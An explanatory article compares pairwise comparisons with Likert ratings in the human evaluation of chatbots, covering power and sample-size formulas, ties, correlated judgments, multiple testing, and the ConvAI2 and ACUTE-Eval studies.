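# Pairwise Comparison and Likert Ratings in the Human Evaluation of Chatbots

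## Two ways to ask people which chatbot is better

In human evaluation of chatbots, people talk to conversational AI systems, or read their conversations, and judge how good they are. Two methods are common. In a Likert rating, a person scores one chatbot or reply on a short ordered scale, such as 1 to 5, without being shown another for comparison. In a pairwise comparison, a person sees the dialogues or replies of two chatbots and picks the better one. Developers use both methods to find out whether a new system improves on an old one. Most of the judges are crowdworkers, who are paid per task through an online platform, so every judgment costs money. Developers want to know which method finds real differences with fewer judgments and fewer person-hours, the total paid working time of everyone who chats with the systems or judges them.

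By 2026 researchers routinely ask one language model to grade another, but they still ask people too, partly because models predict the preferences of crowds much better than those of individuals. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four chatbots side by side and rank them, then had the language model GPT-4o simulate each person and rank the same four. The simulated rankings were almost the same as the human ones when pooled, but not when compared person by person. GPT-4o picked a person's favourite 40% of the time when it read their actual conversations and 32% of the time when it held its own, compared with 25% for random guessing. The people's own scores and rankings from the same session agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. GPT-4o was already an old model when the paper appeared, so a newer one might close some of that gap.

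Human judging has also become a large business. The crowdsourced leaderboard Arena, which ranks chatbots by pairwise votes from the public, is one that every major AI lab uses, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 paid participants to compare 28 chatbots in pairs, on the argument that automated tests miss how well a system keeps track of context, adapts its tone or earns trust. (All three work for Prolific, a company that supplies paid participants, so they have an interest in the argument.)

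### One example, judged both ways

Suppose five people each chat with two invented chatbots, Ash and Birch. Each person scores each chatbot from 1 to 5 right after talking to it, and after both chats says which was better.

| Person | Score for Ash | Score for Birch | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | Ash |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | Ash |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | Ash |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | Birch |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | Ash |
| Result | mean 3.6 | mean 3.4 | Ash, 4 to 1 |

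Persons 1 and 3 liked Ash slightly better, but by less than a whole point, so only their choices show the preference. But the choices don't show that person 1 thought both chatbots excellent and person 3 thought both poor, or how strongly anyone preferred one chatbot. If person 2 had scored the pair 5 and 1, the gap between the means would have grown from 0.2 to 0.8, and the vote would still have been four to one.

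Ash's win rate, the share of comparisons it wins against this opponent, is 80%. Its win margin, or lead, is three votes in the pairwise data (four wins minus one loss) and 0.2 points in the rating data.

Five votes are too few to produce a statistically significant result, even if one system is much better than the other. A result is statistically significant if it would be rare, by convention occurring less than 5% of the time, were the two systems equally good. If Ash and Birch were equally good, each vote would be like a coin toss, and five tosses split four to one or more unevenly, in either direction, more than a third of the time. Even a unanimous vote would occur once in 16 tries, or about 6% of the time, which is still above the 5% threshold.

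Statistical power is the chance that a study finds a significant difference when a difference of a stated size exists. Power grows with the number of judgments, though more slowly than people tend to expect. If Ash wins 60% of comparisons in the long run, a study with 100 votes has slightly less than a 50% chance of finding a significant difference. So when a study finds no significant difference, the two chatbots may be equally good, or the study may have been too small. Researchers call a method sensitive if it readily finds significant differences for a given amount of data or work, and most of the dispute over whether to use ratings or comparisons is about sensitivity.

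### What the judge looks at

Whether they use ratings or comparisons, researchers must also decide how much of a conversation each judgment covers. People can judge every reply (per-turn) or the whole conversation once (per-dialogue). Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) tried all four combinations in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*. In their pairwise per-turn version, a crowdworker writes a message, sees a reply from each chatbot, and picks one, and the conversation continues from that reply. In the pairwise per-dialogue version, the judge reads two finished conversations side by side.

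Judging turn by turn draws attention to small differences between replies. A single judgment at the end can cover the whole conversation, whose quality depends on more than the quality of each reply. But psychologists have found that people forming an overall impression tend to give extra weight to what came first and last, which can distort this judgment.

Finished conversations are either human-model chats or self-chats. In a human-model chat, a person talks with a chatbot, and researchers record the conversation so that the same person or someone else can judge it. In a self-chat, one chatbot plays both speakers, which takes no human time. Li, Weston and Roller (2019), who argued for comparing whole dialogues in *ACUTE-EVAL*, used both kinds. Roller, Boureau and colleagues (2020) reported in *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* that results from self-chats closely tracked those from human-model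 chats for most systems but not all. Smith and colleagues recommend some scepticism about self-chats, because no human is there to steer the conversation and see how the system copes.

Whether the judge took part in the conversation also seems to matter. In *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, Finch and Choi (2020) used 100 conversations from the Alexa Prize, Amazon's chatbot competition for universities. Users had already scored the conversations from 1 to 5, and one of the two researchers re-scored them from the transcripts. Inter-annotator agreement between the users and this expert was only 0.13, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Users gave 20 of the conversations the top score, while the expert gave it to three. With only one expert and 100 conversations, the study points to a possible problem but doesn't reliably measure its size.

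### Ordinary practice: the ConvAI2 competition

*The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva et al., 2019) describes a competition that illustrates how researchers normally collect ratings. The competition ran in 2018 as part of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and drew 23 entrants. The organisers screened the entries with automatic measures, then had crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform evaluate six of the best. The worker and the chatbot each received a persona, a few invented facts such as having four children or liking to ski, and got to know each other in a dialogue of four to six turns. The worker then answered a single question, "How much did you enjoy talking to this user?", with a score from 1 to 4. The organisers collected 100 of these evaluations for each system.

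The winner, Lost in Conversation, scored 3.11. Hugging Face came second with 2.68, and the weakest of the six systems scored 1.6. Human partners, rated the same way, scored 3.48. The gaps lower in the table were small. Third and fourth place were only 0.11 points apart, and 100 ratings per system are hardly enough to show which was better.

The workers' ratings overturned the result of the automatic round, which Hugging Face had won by a wide margin. Looking for the reason, the organisers noticed that Hugging Face's system asked too many questions. Over its 100 conversations, it opened a reply with a question word 107 times, against 12 times for human partners, and the automatic measures could not capture this. One of those measures, which counts overlapping words, was so crude that a bot answering every message with "i am you to do and your is like" would have beaten every entrant on it.

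Human ratings could be unreliable too. The organisers also let unpaid volunteers chat with the systems over Facebook Messenger and Telegram. One volunteer typed little except "Bye" and gave the chatbot five out of five. Many of the dialogues were senseless or offensive, and the organisers had no systematic way to filter them out, so they discarded all of the volunteers' results.

### Complaints about ratings

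The oldest complaint is that some raters are generous and others harsh. Kulikov, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling*, calculated the average score each rater gave the same chatbot and found that these averages varied widely. They named the problem annotator bias. If one system happens to get more of the generous raters, its scores will be inflated relative to the others. For this reason, *Multi-Turn Beam Search for Neural Dialogue Modeling* (2019), which uses ratings from 332 people, rejects comparing systems directly by their raw scores.

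Differences in raters' harshness mostly cancel out when the same person rates both systems. After ConvAI2, two annotators re-scored a random sample of conversations from the top two systems without knowing which was which. The crowdworkers had given the sample averages of 2.8 for Hugging Face and 3.29 for Lost in Conversation. The first annotator gave 2.47 and 2.78, and the second gave 2.0 and 2.71. Both annotators scored more harshly than the crowdworkers, but all three sets of ratings put Lost in Conversation ahead. If each system has its own raters, differences in harshness add noise to the gap between the systems' scores, and researchers have to collect more ratings or correct for it statistically.

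A second complaint, made by Li and colleagues and later by Roller and colleagues, is that the first system a person rates can affect all of that person's later scores. A middling chatbot looks better after a terrible one than after a superb one. This complaint rests on a claim from psychology that people are worse at placing a single thing on an absolute scale than at telling which of two things is greater.

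Scores are also hard to compare across studies. *What makes a good conversation?* (2019) reports an evaluation modelled on ConvAI2's, with the same enjoyment scale, more than 100 crowdworkers per system and the same statistical correction for harsh and generous raters. But the corrected scores of the two studies were not comparable, so the paper uses raw scores instead. Since the pool of raters can change over time, researchers who want to show that a new chatbot beats an old one usually have to pay for new ratings of the old one too. A common scale would not solve this problem, but it would remove another obstacle to comparison. Of the 20 papers that Finch and Choi surveyed, nine rated fluency, and they used four different scales for it, ranging from 0–2 to 1–10.

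Roller and colleagues add that holding a conversation and then scoring it is slow, and that the scores often fail to distinguish systems that do differ. Many of these criticisms come from one research group at Facebook that had a rival method, so the claim that the scores are insensitive, in particular, needs evidence from direct tests.

### Complaints about pairwise comparison

A win rate only measures how a chatbot compares with others. One chatbot could beat another nine times in ten even if people disliked talking to both, whereas a ConvAI2 score at least places a chatbot between "not at all" and the 3.48 that human partners scored. Researchers can recover some of this information by including human conversations in the comparisons, as Li and colleagues did, but the result still only shows how chatbots compare with humans.

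The number of matchups also grows quickly. Eight systems need eight batches of ratings, but a round-robin tournament, in which every system meets every other, needs 28 pairings. The 28 chatbots in the study by Petrova and colleagues have 378 possible pairings, and an algorithm kept choosing the matchups with the most uncertain outcomes instead of covering all pairings evenly. Smith and colleagues consider this growth in pairings a weakness of comparison when the aim is to rank a set of systems. They also point out that a new chatbot forces researchers to reassess the old ones, just as with ratings. Roller and colleagues stress that old conversations can be reused in new comparisons. Both points hold, because researchers can reuse the recorded conversations but must pay for new votes.

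In the single-turn version of pairwise comparison, which is the cheapest, a judge reads a conversation so far, usually one between two humans, and chooses between two candidate next replies. This version has a worse problem, because a chatbot that says the same thing every few turns will pass the test when the judge sees only one of its replies. In *What makes a good conversation?*, the 2019 study modelled on ConvAI2, repetition across turns was the basic chatbot's biggest weakness, and suppressing it brought scores close to human level on every quality except humanness.

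This problem comes from judging a single reply, not from comparing. Finch and Choi found that in 16 of the 20 papers they reviewed, judges assessed replies to a fixed excerpt, mostly with numerical scores, and those ratings didn't capture repetition either. Comparing whole dialogues solves the problem, but researchers must then pay one group of people to chat with the systems and another to read the conversations and choose between them. Self-chats remove the cost of the first group, and reusing each conversation in several comparisons spreads that cost out.

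## How many judgments each method needs in theory

Researchers can estimate how many judgments a study needs before they pay for any. *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (2022) explains that statistical power depends on the true difference between two systems, the variance of human judgments and the number of judgments. Its data give some evidence that most human evaluations of machine translation systems are too small. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level, which means accepting a one-in-five chance of missing a real difference of the size they planned for.

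### Sample size for comparisons

Suppose one chatbot wins a share 0.5 + δ of its comparisons against another in the long run, so δ is 0.1 for a 60% win rate. In a study with n votes, the observed win rate will differ from the long-run rate by chance. The typical size of this difference, called the standard error, is about 1/(2√n) when the two chatbots are closely matched, or 5 percentage points with 100 votes.

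If the chatbots were equally good, the observed win rate would land within 1.96 standard errors of 50% in 95% of studies, so a result outside that range is significant. Call this multiplier z₁. For 80% power, the true win rate must lie another 0.84 standard errors (z₂) beyond the edge of the range, because chance will then pull the observed rate back inside in only 20% of studies. So δ has to equal (z₁ + z₂)/(2√n), and solving for n gives

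n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² / (4δ²) ≈ 1.96/δ²

(The second 1.96 is 2.80² divided by 4. It matches z₁ only by coincidence.)

| Win rate | δ | Votes for 80% power | Votes for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.02 | 4,906 | 6,567 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 785 | 1,051 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 196 | 263 |
| 65% | 0.15 | 87 | 117 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 49 | 66 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed. If a new version of a chatbot beats the old one 52% of the time, its developer needs almost 5,000 votes to show it.

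The calculation uses an approximation that Noether published in 1987 and that software still uses, for example the R function *signtest* (powertools documentation, 2025). The approximation slightly overstates power. Votes come in whole numbers, so an exact test needs a slightly higher threshold, and 196 votes at a 60% win rate give about 77% power rather than 80%.

### Sample size for ratings

The reasoning for ratings is the same, but the noise is now the spread of the scores. If the ratings have a standard deviation of s and each system gets n of them, the standard error of the gap between the two means is s√(2/n). The true gap has to be z₁ + z₂ of these standard errors. Dividing the gap by s gives the effect size, d, and the formula becomes

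n per system ≈ 2(z₁ + z₂)² / d² ≈ 15.7/d²

Lehr (1992), in *SIXTEEN S-SQUARED OVER D-SQUARED*, rounded 15.7 up to 16 and recommended that statisticians in the drug industry memorise the result. Lehr also noted that 8 replaces 16 for a test on a single sample. A set of votes is a single sample with a variance of about 1/4, so this version gives 2/δ², which is almost exactly the formula for comparisons.

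If ratings in the ConvAI2 competition had a standard deviation of one point, the formula gives about 85 ratings per system to detect the 0.43-point gap between first and second place, and about 1,300 to detect the 0.11-point gap between third and fourth. The organisers had 100 ratings per system.

Readers often can't check whether a published study had enough ratings. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined experiments with Likert ratings in papers from EMNLP 2019, a language-processing conference. The papers did not report the number of ratings per item for 34% of the experiments, or the number of workers for 28%. Larger studies also tended to report slightly smaller effects. This can happen when small studies get published mainly if luck has inflated their results. A researcher who takes d from an earlier paper may therefore plan for too few ratings.

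### One difference, measured both ways

If two chatbots' mean ratings differ by 0.4 standard deviations, the rating formula gives 15.7/0.16, or about 98 ratings per system and 196 in all.

To calculate the number of comparisons, researchers must convert d into a win rate, which requires an assumption about how people choose. A simple one is that a judge forms a separate impression of each chatbot, each as noisy as a rating, and picks the chatbot that made the better impression. The difference between two independent impressions has a standard deviation √2 times that of one, so the better chatbot wins with probability Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x. For d = 0.4, the win rate is about 61%, and the study needs about 158 comparisons.

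| Effect size d | Ratings per system | Win rate | Comparisons | Dialogues read: ratings | Dialogues read: comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 392 | 55.6% | 621 | 785 | 1,241 |
| 0.4 | 98 | 61.1% | 158 | 196 | 316 |
| 0.6 | 44 | 66.4% | 73 | 87 | 145 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 71.4% | 43 | 49 | 86 |

On this assumption, pairwise comparison needs fewer judgments than Likert rating but more reading. Each judge evaluates both chatbots, as two raters would, but reports only which was better, not by how much. When differences are small, this requires π/2 times as many judgments (about 57% more) as it would if judges also reported the size of the difference.

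Comparison can match rating if a direct choice is less noisy than the difference between two ratings. For 98 comparisons to be enough, so that judges read the same 196 dialogues under both methods, the win rate would have to be about 64%. With the gap between the chatbots still at 0.4, the noise in each choice would have to fall by 22%, from 1.41 to about 1.10 standard deviations. For very small gaps, it would have to fall by 20%. So if judges spend most of their time reading, the theoretical case for comparison depends on whether putting two dialogues side by side removes about a fifth of the noise.

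The example also assumes that the noise is bell-shaped and the same size for both chatbots, that there are no ties, and that every rating comes from a new person and a new dialogue.

If the same person rates both chatbots, part of the noise cancels. With a correlation of 0.3 between a person's two ratings, the study needs 69 people instead of 98 pairs of people who each rate one chatbot. The same cancellation occurs when a person chooses between the chatbots. It reduces the number of comparisons from 158 to 112, so the ratio between the methods hardly changes.

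Rounding hid two of the five preferences in the example of Ash and Birch, but such losses mostly average out over many ratings. Rounding to whole points adds a variance of about 1/12 of a squared point, so if the unrounded scores have a standard deviation of one point, the study needs about 8% more ratings. The loss is worse if most people give the top score, because they then can't give a better chatbot a higher one.

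When judges talk to both chatbots themselves, they have already spent time on the conversations, so asking for a choice as well as two scores adds only a few seconds.

### Whether choices are less noisy than scores

A choice between two items carries at most one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, while a rating on a 5-point scale can carry up to 2.3 bits. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) argued in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* that choices can still be more informative than scores, even though anyone can turn two scores into a choice by checking which is higher. People don't choose by first scoring both items in their heads, so a direct choice may contain less noise than one that a researcher reconstructs from scores.

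In their model, every item has a true quality. A score is that quality plus random noise with standard deviation s. A judge comparing two items picks the first if its quality minus the second's, plus random noise with standard deviation σ, is positive. This rule for comparisons is the Thurstone model, which dates from 1927.

Their theorem concerns the error in estimating the qualities of m items from n judgments, with the judgments spread evenly. They measured the minimax risk, which is the smallest expected squared error that any estimation method can guarantee in the worst case. When n is large enough, the risk per item is

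scores: m s²/n

choices: between 0.0008 κ · m σ²/n and (5/κ²) · m σ²/n

where κ = Φ(2B/σ) × (1 − Φ(2B/σ)), and B is the largest distance allowed between an item's quality and the average. If B is large compared with the noise, κ is tiny and the upper limit rises steeply. A chatbot that wins every vote is clearly better, but the votes hardly show how much better.

Adding judgments reduces the error at the same rate under both methods, and adding items increases it at the same rate under both. Which method is more accurate therefore depends on how noisy the two kinds of judgment are and how far apart the items are, not on the size of the study. Shah and colleagues recommend measuring the noise of both methods in a small trial on items with known answers, which is hard to do for chatbots because nobody knows the right answer.

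The theorem doesn't determine how much the noise must fall to change which method needs fewer judgments. Since κ can't exceed 1/4, the upper limit for choices is at least 400,000 times the lower one, a gap too wide to show whether a fall of a fifth is enough. Lee and Courtade's *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons* later improved the lower limits for this family of models. The theorem also counts judgments, not the items people read to make them. It concerns estimating how good each item is, which is harder than detecting which of two is better.

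The experiments are more informative. In each of seven tasks on Mechanical Turk, Shah and colleagues randomly assigned 100 workers either to give numerical answers or to compare items in pairs. They turned the numbers into choices by comparing each worker's consecutive answers, and counted a tie as half an error. A year later they revised several of the figures in a longer paper, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015).

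| Task | Error in 2014: comparing, scoring | Revised error: comparing, scoring | Revised time: comparing, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6%, 18% | 6%, 17% | 98 s, 181 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13%, 17% | 13%, 17% | 31 s, 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17%, 46% | 17%, 20% | 84 s, 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40%, 46% | 40%, 42% | 316 s, 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20%, 31% | 20%, 29% | 66 s, 134 s |
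| Quality of advertising taglines | 29%, 31% | 44%, 42% | 251 s, 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22%, 27% | 31%, 35% | 105 s, 185 s |

Comparing did better than scoring on all seven tasks in the first version and on six in the revised version, where several leads were small. The first five tasks have right answers, so their error rates can be used to estimate the noise roughly. If the noise is bell-shaped and all pairs in a task are equally hard, the revised rates imply that choices were less noisy than score differences, by about 39% for circles, 34% for piano notes, 20% for spelling, 15% for ages and 12% for distances. Only circles and piano notes clearly pass the threshold of a fifth, and the gap for spelling is small enough that it could be chance.

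None of the tasks used dialogues. The closest are probably the taglines and the search results, which also call for opinions. For these tasks, "error" means how often workers disagreed with each other, and it was nearly equal for the two methods. In the final 2016 version of the longer paper, Shah et al. conclude only that a choice is usually less noisy than the difference between two scores (σ < √2·s). The 2015 text made the stronger assumption that a choice is less noisy than a single score.

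Comparing was faster in all seven tasks, often taking little more than half as long. But these times are for the whole task, not for each answer. Adding a second dialogue also doubles the reading, whereas looking at a second circle takes almost no time. Only experiments with chatbots can show how long the two methods take when people judge dialogues.

Shah and colleagues also combined several people's answers. For three tasks, they repeatedly drew five workers from each group and estimated the true values from their answers. Choices gave smaller squared errors for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and piano notes (0.444 against 0.508), while scores did slightly better for spelling (0.350 against 0.358). Choices recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks. The result for distances looks doubtful, however, because the ranking from scores put only about 54% of city pairs in the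 right order, which is hard to reconcile with a revised error rate of 20% for individual workers. The combined results are the same in both papers even though the individual error rates changed, so they may come from the older data.

### Margins in real votes

Using the formula for comparisons requires knowing what win rates to expect. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, measured win rates in two public datasets from 2023. One came from Chatbot Arena (now the Arena leaderboard), where visitors write their own prompts. It contained 34 pairs of chatbots with at least 200 votes each, excluding ties. The other, with 15 pairs, came from MT-Bench, where people compare chatbots' answers to a fixed set of questions. Lee planned for 90% power, which makes the formula 2.63/δ².

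| Position among the pairs | Arena: margin δ, votes needed | MT-Bench: margin δ, votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.321, 26 votes | 0.285, 32 votes |
| Lowest quarter | 0.190, 73 votes | 0.187, 75 votes |
| Lowest tenth | 0.082, 395 votes | 0.047, 1,175 votes |

Lee writes in the abstract that most comparisons have small margins and need far more votes than researchers usually collect. But in the table, the median Arena pair had a win rate of 82%, and three quarters of the pairs needed no more than 73 votes, though all of them had at least 200. Lee thinks one-sided contests are over-represented because they tend to attract more votes.

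Close contests need the most votes. Six of the 34 Arena pairs (17.6%) had win rates between 40% and 60%. The median margin among those six was 0.072, which takes 506 votes to detect, or about 380 at the usual 80% power. Three of the 15 MT-Bench pairs also fell in that range, and their median margin takes 1,878 votes to detect. Lee argues that typical Arena budgets, which Lee puts at 500 votes or fewer, are too small for open-ended evaluations of such pairs, and that researchers should report these evaluations as underpowered instead of treating the chatbots as equal. Among pairs that Lee could follow from their first 50 votes to 200 or more, those that started close stayed close. Developers who compare a new version with the previous one probably face close contests more often than the median Arena pair suggests.

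In two other datasets, Lee found that close contests made up 14.2% of comparisons of generated images, slightly less than on Arena, and 41% of comparisons of generated code, more than twice the Arena share. These figures are less reliable because Lee included comparisons with as few as ten votes. A system that wins 75% of the time in the long run has about a 22% chance of winning only four to six votes out of ten, which would make the contest look close.

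Lee also argues that a fixed set of questions makes differences easier to detect. The variance in preferences across prompts on MT-Bench was about two thirds of that on Arena, and MT-Bench gave clearer results from samples of the same size. But the margins in the table are no larger on MT-Bench than on Arena, and with 15 pairs the uncertainty is large.

Concentrating votes on the most revealing kinds of prompt can also save money. Lee proved that this can help if most of the difference between chatbots shows up in a few kinds of prompt, but can't help much if all kinds are about equally revealing. When Lee replayed existing votes, the method gave no benefit on Arena. On MT-Bench it raised average power from 6.7% to 8.1%, barely above the 5% that chance alone would give.

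Lee suggests running a pilot of 30 to 100 votes to plan the full study. In one example, a chatbot wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, so δ is 0.06 and the full study needs about 731 votes. But 50 votes are too few to estimate the win rate that precisely, since the 95% range for the true rate runs from about 42% to 70%. At 70% the study would need 66 votes, and at 50% there would be no difference to detect. A pilot can show that one chatbot wins by a wide margin, but when the two are close, it is safer to decide what win rate would matter in practice and plan for that.

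### Ties

The formula for comparisons counts only votes for one chatbot or the other. In *Extending Power and Sample Size Approaches Developed for McNemar's Procedure*, Hoover (2005) pointed out that textbooks and software for this kind of test ignored neutral outcomes, and adapted an existing method to include them.

If researchers allow ties and then drop them, they have to collect n/(1 − t) votes, where n is the number of votes needed without ties and t is the share of ties. In Lee's Arena data, the median pair had 11.4% ties and the close pairs had 21.1%. At a 60% win rate among the other votes, the requirement rises from 196 votes to about 221 for the median pair and 249 for the close pairs.

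Counting each tie as half a vote for each side gives almost the same total, because it shrinks the noise as well as the margin. Lee calculated that half votes reduce the margin of the closest tenth of pairs from 0.133 to 0.105 in one version of the data, and concluded that such pairs need many more votes. Lee did not account for the drop in noise, and so overestimated how many more votes they need.

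Banning ties can increase the number of votes needed. If the 21.1% who see no difference have to choose and do so at random, the study needs about 315 votes. If they do have a slight preference, a forced choice records it, and the study needs fewer votes.

### Judgments that are not independent

Both formulas treat every judgment as a separate piece of evidence. Reusing conversations breaks this rule. If a chatbot happens to do unusually well in one conversation, everyone who reads it will tend to favour that chatbot. When k people judge each pair of conversations, the study needs more judgments by a factor of

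1 + (k − 1)ρ

where ρ measures how alike the judgments on the same pair are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.

With five judges per pair and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so the number of votes needed rises from 196 to 353. Researchers need only about 71 pairs of conversations instead of 196, so reusing pairs can still be worthwhile if collecting conversations is expensive. But extra judges can't replace conversations indefinitely. With 20 pairs of conversations and ρ = 0.2, votes from even an unlimited number of judges provide no more information than 100 independent votes. The same factor applies to ratings when several people score the same conversation.

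Lee calculated an extreme case where all votes belong to a single group, as if everyone judged the same pair of conversations. At a 55% win rate, a ρ of 0.0001 raises the number of votes needed from 1,051 to 1,174, and with a ρ of 0.001 no number of votes is enough. Lee's Arena data don't have this problem because almost every vote on a given pair of chatbots came from a different prompt, but a laboratory study that reuses a small set of conversations might.

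Repeated judgments by one worker have a similar effect. Suppose 20 workers each compare the same two chatbots ten times, and votes by the same worker have a ρ of 0.1 because some people consistently prefer one chatbot's style. The 200 votes are then worth about 105 independent votes. Lee checked for similarity between votes on the same prompt, but that check can't detect it between votes by the same person.

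The number of ratings needed depends heavily on how workers are assigned to chatbots. Suppose each worker gives ten ratings, and differences in harshness between workers make up 30% of the variance. If each worker rates only one of the two chatbots, the number needed rises by a factor of 3.7, from the 98 ratings per system in the earlier example to 363. If each worker rates both chatbots five times, the differences in harshness cancel out, and about 69 ratings per system are enough, provided that workers don't also differ in which chatbot they prefer. The assignment of workers alone therefore changes the number needed about fivefold, much more than the choice between rating and comparing does in the worked example.

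After collecting judgments, researchers can correct for dependence by averaging each worker's judgments and treating the worker as the unit of analysis, or by using a statistical model with separate terms for workers and conversations. Either correction gives accurate error margins but doesn't restore the lost statistical power.

### Many tests at once

At a 5% significance level, an average of one in 20 tests of equally good systems gives a false positive. If all eight chatbots in a round-robin tournament were equally good and the 28 tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 76%.

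The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. For 28 tests, z₁ rises from 1.96 to about 3.12, and detecting a 60% win rate takes 393 votes per pairing instead of 196, or about 11,000 in all. For five tests, each at the 1% level, Lehr gives a coefficient of 23.5 instead of 16, so the study needs about 50% more judgments. Ratings require the same proportional increase, but each rating of a chatbot counts in all seven of its pairings, while a vote counts directly in only one unless researchers pool the votes with a model such as Bradley-Terry, which gives each chatbot a single strength score.

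The number of tests also grows when people judge several qualities, such as fluency, interest and humanness, or when researchers check the results before voting ends. Someone who checks at five equally spaced points and stops at the first significant result has about a 14% chance of a false alarm instead of 5%. Researchers can avoid most of these problems by choosing one main comparison and one stopping point in advance.

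## The 2019 tournament compared with earlier published ratings

The case for comparing whole dialogues rests largely on a round-robin tournament that Li and colleagues ran in 2019. They compared its results with ratings that earlier papers had published for many of the same chatbots, and concluded that their method, ACUTE-Eval, finds significant differences more often than ratings do and in fewer person-hours. Other researchers soon relied on this conclusion. *XPersona* (2020), which tests chatbots in several languages, describes ratings as expensive and requiring many samples, cites Li and colleagues, and uses ACUTE-Eval instead.

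### How ACUTE-Eval works

1. Researchers collect conversations from each chatbot, either human-model chats or self-chats. They can reuse conversations from earlier papers.
2. A crowdworker sees two whole conversations side by side, one from each chatbot. The chatbots' lines appear in two different colours. The other speakers' lines are grey, because the worker should ignore how good they are.
3. The worker answers a question such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" by picking one of the two chatbots. Ties are not allowed. The researchers also ask for a short written reason.
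4. Every worker's first pair is a control, which sets a conversation between two humans against one between a human and a weak chatbot. The researchers discard all the votes of anyone who fails to prefer the human, and of anyone who never gives a reason.
5. The researchers count the remaining votes and apply a binomial test, the same coin-toss calculation as in the example of Ash and Birch.

Li and colleagues also limit how much any one worker or conversation can affect the result. If an experiment compares ten pairs of chatbots, each worker may judge only ten pairs of conversations. No pair of conversations appears twice. In early trials, the limit on workers was important for reproducing results. As a further check, Li and colleagues compared a chatbot with itself on three of their questions, and the votes split close to 50–50 each time.

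Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) reported in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* that their chatbot BlenderBot beat Google's Meena in 75% of comparisons on engagingness and 65% on humanness. *LEGOEval* (2021), which presents a toolkit for running such studies, repeated the comparison with 114 new votes and got similar results, 72% and 68%. Both differ from the original figures by three points, which is within the margin of error of about eight points for a sample of that size, though a preference this large is also easy to reproduce.

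### The PersonaChat round robin

Most of the tournament used PersonaChat, the getting-to-know-you task from the ConvAI2 competition. Three of the seven chatbots came from ConvAI2: the winner, Lost in Conversation; the runner-up, Hugging Face; and Key-Value, a simple baseline from the organisers. Three more came from *What makes a good conversation?*. Repetition-controlled avoids repeating itself, Inquisitive also changes how often it asks questions, and Interesting builds on Repetition-controlled by using rarer words. The last was Polyencoder, a retrieval model, which picks its replies from a stock of sentences written by people instead of composing them. Conversations between two humans served as an eighth contestant, which made 28 pairings.

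Li and colleagues reused conversations from the earlier studies for six of the chatbots, about 100 for each, and collected new ones for Polyencoder. On engagingness, the votes produced this order: humans, Polyencoder, Lost in Conversation, Interesting, Hugging Face, Inquisitive, Key-Value, Repetition-controlled.

| Matchup | First system's win rate, human-model chats | First system's win rate, self-chats |
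|---|---|---|
| Humans v. Polyencoder | 53% | 61% |
| Humans v. Lost in Conversation | 65% | 60% |
| Humans v. Interesting | 52% | 63% |
| Polyencoder v. Lost in Conversation | 53% | 55% |
| Polyencoder v. Repetition-controlled | 69% | 74% |
| Interesting v. Repetition-controlled | 66% | 73% |
| Lost in Conversation v. Hugging Face | 54% | 81% |
| Hugging Face v. Key-Value | 55% | 26% |
| Hugging Face v. Repetition-controlled | 54% | 42% |

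(For the humans, both columns use conversations between two people.)

Li and colleagues point out that the order contains no cycles, where one chatbot beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first. But most neighbours in the order were nearly level. Polyencoder's 53% against Lost in Conversation would take about 2,200 votes to confirm at 80% power, and the bottom two chatbots tied at 50%. The votes separate the top of the order from the bottom much better than neighbours from each other.

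The results also show roughly how many votes each pairing received. Humans beat Interesting 59% of the time on humanness, and Li and colleagues counted this as significant, which requires at least about 120 votes in a two-sided test. A 57% win rate on interestingness was apparently not significant, so there were probably fewer than 240 votes. With only about 100 conversations per chatbot, some conversations must have appeared in several votes of the same pairing. The binomial test treats those votes as independent, so it slightly overstates their significance. Li and colleagues also test every pairing at the 5% level and mention no correction for multiple tests.

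### Counting the significant results

The left half of each table comparing the two methods shows win rates from the votes, with the winner in the column and the loser in the row. The right half, headed "win margin", shows the difference between the two systems' mean ratings in an earlier paper and is not based on the votes. For example, Interesting beat Repetition-controlled on interestingness in 71% of comparisons, and the "win margin" of 0.04 means that its mean rating in the earlier study was 0.04 points higher on a four-point scale. The right half is blank where the two systems were not rated in the same study.

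Besides PersonaChat, Li and colleagues tested four chatbots and humans on a second task, from *Wizard of Wikipedia* (2018). In this task, one speaker looks up facts about a topic during the conversation. All ten of the task's matchups had published ratings of engagingness. The table below gives the counts for every matchup with published ratings.

| Question and type of conversation | Matchups with ratings | Significant by ratings | Significant by votes |
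|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia, engagingness, human-model chats | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| PersonaChat, interestingness, human-model chats | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| PersonaChat, humanness, human-model chats | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| PersonaChat, engagingness, human-model chats | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| PersonaChat, engagingness, self-chats | 9 | 5 | 9 |

Li and colleagues also had votes on matchups without published ratings. With those included, six of the ten pairings differed significantly on interestingness and five on humanness.

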